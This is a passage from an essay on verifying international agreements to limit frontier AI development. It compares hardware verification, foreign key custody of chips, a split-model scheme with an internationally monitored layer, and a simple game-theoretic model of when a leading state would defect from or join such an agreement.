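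The equipment is still at an early stage. *If you can't trust then verify* presents a similar system by the researcher Naci Cankaya and stresses that many parts need extensive work. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes plans for small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes watching the link between the data center and the outside world to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust.

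Large AI data centers are hard to hide, which helps inspectors, although the outside of a data center shows little about what the chips are doing. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and that large data centers are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* contrasts this with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

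The newer proposals for limiting frontier development mostly follow this approach. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Auditors need access and records for this, but not a key. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) recommends that the United States prepare for a possible slowdown in the automation of AI research. Its seven areas of work include diplomacy as well as verification for parties that distrust each other, but not foreign control of models. It also recommends that the United States extend its lead over China, partly to increase its leverage in negotiations. Even supporters of international agreements may therefore want to keep the advantage that custody would put at risk.

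A home state would find verification easier to accept than key custody because it could always refuse a request for evidence and keep its model running. Its rivals would learn of the refusal but could not stop the chips.

### A data center that does part of every calculation

Scher and Thiergart suggest having an internationally monitored site compute one layer of a model, which also avoids giving outsiders a key. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and computing each piece uses every layer. For each piece, the home state's unmonitored machines would have to send their half-finished calculation to the monitored site, wait for the result and then finish the calculation.

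For a state that fears a shutdown, a divided model is worse than a license. A licensed chip keeps running until its allowance is used up, but a divided model would stop immediately if the monitored site holding its missing layer stopped replying. A fire, a cut cable or a missile at that site could stop every copy in the country. Backup sites would reduce the danger, but each would need the missing layer, giving thieves another place to steal it from.

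The arrangement could also reveal more than license requests do. The monitored site would mostly receive strings of numbers from the middle of a calculation, which are hard to interpret. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest also sending it all the inputs and outputs, so it can rerun a small sample and check that everything matches. The site would then receive every question officials put to the model.

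The home state might get around the scheme by training a replacement for the missing layer. The layer's inputs and outputs would pass through the state's own machines, giving it the training examples it would need. Scher and Thiergart say the scheme works only if the missing part is very difficult to replace.

### Why an agreement without enforcement might last longer

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. Under a verification-only agreement, chips produce evidence that a state is following the rules, and other governments retaliate if it isn't. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie expect verification-only agreements to be more stable in most cases, even though ruleset agreements sound stronger.

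Their reason is how quickly the other state can respond. If one state abandons a verification-only agreement and the other notices, the other can start racing the same day because nothing restricts its chips. Under a ruleset, a state that has secretly learned to defeat the locks can race while its rival is still trying to unlock its own chips. The first to cheat therefore gains more under a ruleset, which makes cheating more tempting. Key custody has the same weakness.

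They make an exception for violations that could succeed very quickly. If a few hours of forbidden computing could cause a catastrophe or give one state a decisive advantage, retaliation would come too late and locks would be safer. In April 2025 they did not find this particularly plausible. It may be more plausible now, since Fist and colleagues say that AI is already superhuman at many aspects of cybersecurity and that its abilities there double every five months.

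Verification-only agreements could also collapse more suddenly, because both sides would have many unrestricted chips ready to use. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this could discourage cheating, because states would be less willing to start a more dangerous race.

### When would a confident leader refuse?

A simple model in Aarne and Petrie's report shows how these considerations fit together. Two states have an agreement that each values at 1. If one defects, they race. Winning the race is worth W, and both losing it and a catastrophe that ruins both states are worth 0. If the risk of catastrophe is c and the defector's chance of winning is p, then

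expected value of defecting = W × (1 − c) × p.

The agreement is stable if this is less than 1. Aarne and Petrie take W to be at most 1.5 and c to be at least 10%. Their main text gives 1.5 as a minimum, but their appendix gives it as a maximum. The argument only works with a maximum, because a state that values winning more has more reason to defect. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They expect an uncontrolled race to be more dangerous than that.

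With W at 1.5 and c at 10%, the first two factors multiply to 1.35, so p must be below 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 74%. The main text rounds this to 75%, which is slightly too high because defecting would be worth 1.0125 at that value.

The same calculation can show whether a state would join at all. A leader is more likely to win a race, so it starts with a higher p.

| State | Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of winning | Value of racing | Prefers the agreement? |
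|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 1.5 | 10% | 50% | 0.675 | Yes |
| Modest leader | 1.5 | 10% | 70% | 0.945 | Yes |
| Confident leader | 1.5 | 10% | 80% | 1.08 | No |
| Confident leader that fears a catastrophe more | 1.5 | 20% | 80% | 0.96 | Yes |
| Confident leader that values winning less | 1.3 | 10% | 80% | 0.936 | Yes |

The leader refuses if its chance of winning rises from 70% to 80%, but accepts again if its estimate of the risk doubles. If the risk is above one third, a state that values winning at 1.5 would not race even if it were certain to beat its rival. American and Chinese officials' beliefs about the danger may therefore matter as much as the size of the American lead.

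Aarne and Petrie add that a country that is behind could offer concessions. In this example, the concessions would have to raise the agreement's value to the confident leader by more than 8%, to above 1.08. Trade or access to technology might provide that increase.

Key custody would make a leading state less likely to accept the agreement. Suppose the modest leader thinks the risk of a wrongful shutdown lowers the agreement's value from 1 to 0.9. It values racing at 0.945, so it would now refuse. Verification without a power to block would avoid this loss.

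The model probably makes agreements look too stable, because it gives defeat by a rival the same value as a catastrophe. As Aarne and Petrie admit, most governments would rather lose to other people than be destroyed. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the modest leader's value of racing rises to 0.9 × (0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 1.03, and the leader refuses even an agreement without custody. Nobody can measure these values, so the model is more useful for showing what could change a leader's mind than for predicting its decision.

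### A voluntary offer for AI models

A treaty could also copy the voluntary safeguards offers of the nuclear-weapon states. A leading AI state would list the models it was willing to place under custody, an international agency would choose some of them, and the state could withdraw a model when it wished. The list could go in a separate agreement. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the NPT left the details of safeguards to each country and the IAEA.

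Suppose the United States has ten frontier models and lists six, leaving out the newest ones and those its armed forces use. The agency chooses two of the six, and a foreign key-holder must approve each start. The United States could exercise its right to withdraw without the key-holder's help only if the chips would accept an American signature alone after a notice period of, say, 30 days.

An American government could probably accept this arrangement, because it would risk little. But the arrangement would not reassure a rival much. The rival would know that two of the less important models were locked, and it would have 30 days' warning if the United States wanted to unlock one, but a government preparing for war would use an unlisted model and give no notice. Withdrawal would also matter more than it does for nuclear material, since a state can make unlimited copies of an unlocked model.

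The offer might reassure foreign companies more than foreign militaries. If a treaty required custody of a French developer's models, the developer would at least know that some American competitors faced the same expense and delays. The nuclear offers of 1967 had much the same purpose. A trial with two models would also show whether the locks held and the key-holders responded on time. No government has that evidence yet, and a leading state would be foolish to put its best model under custody without it.
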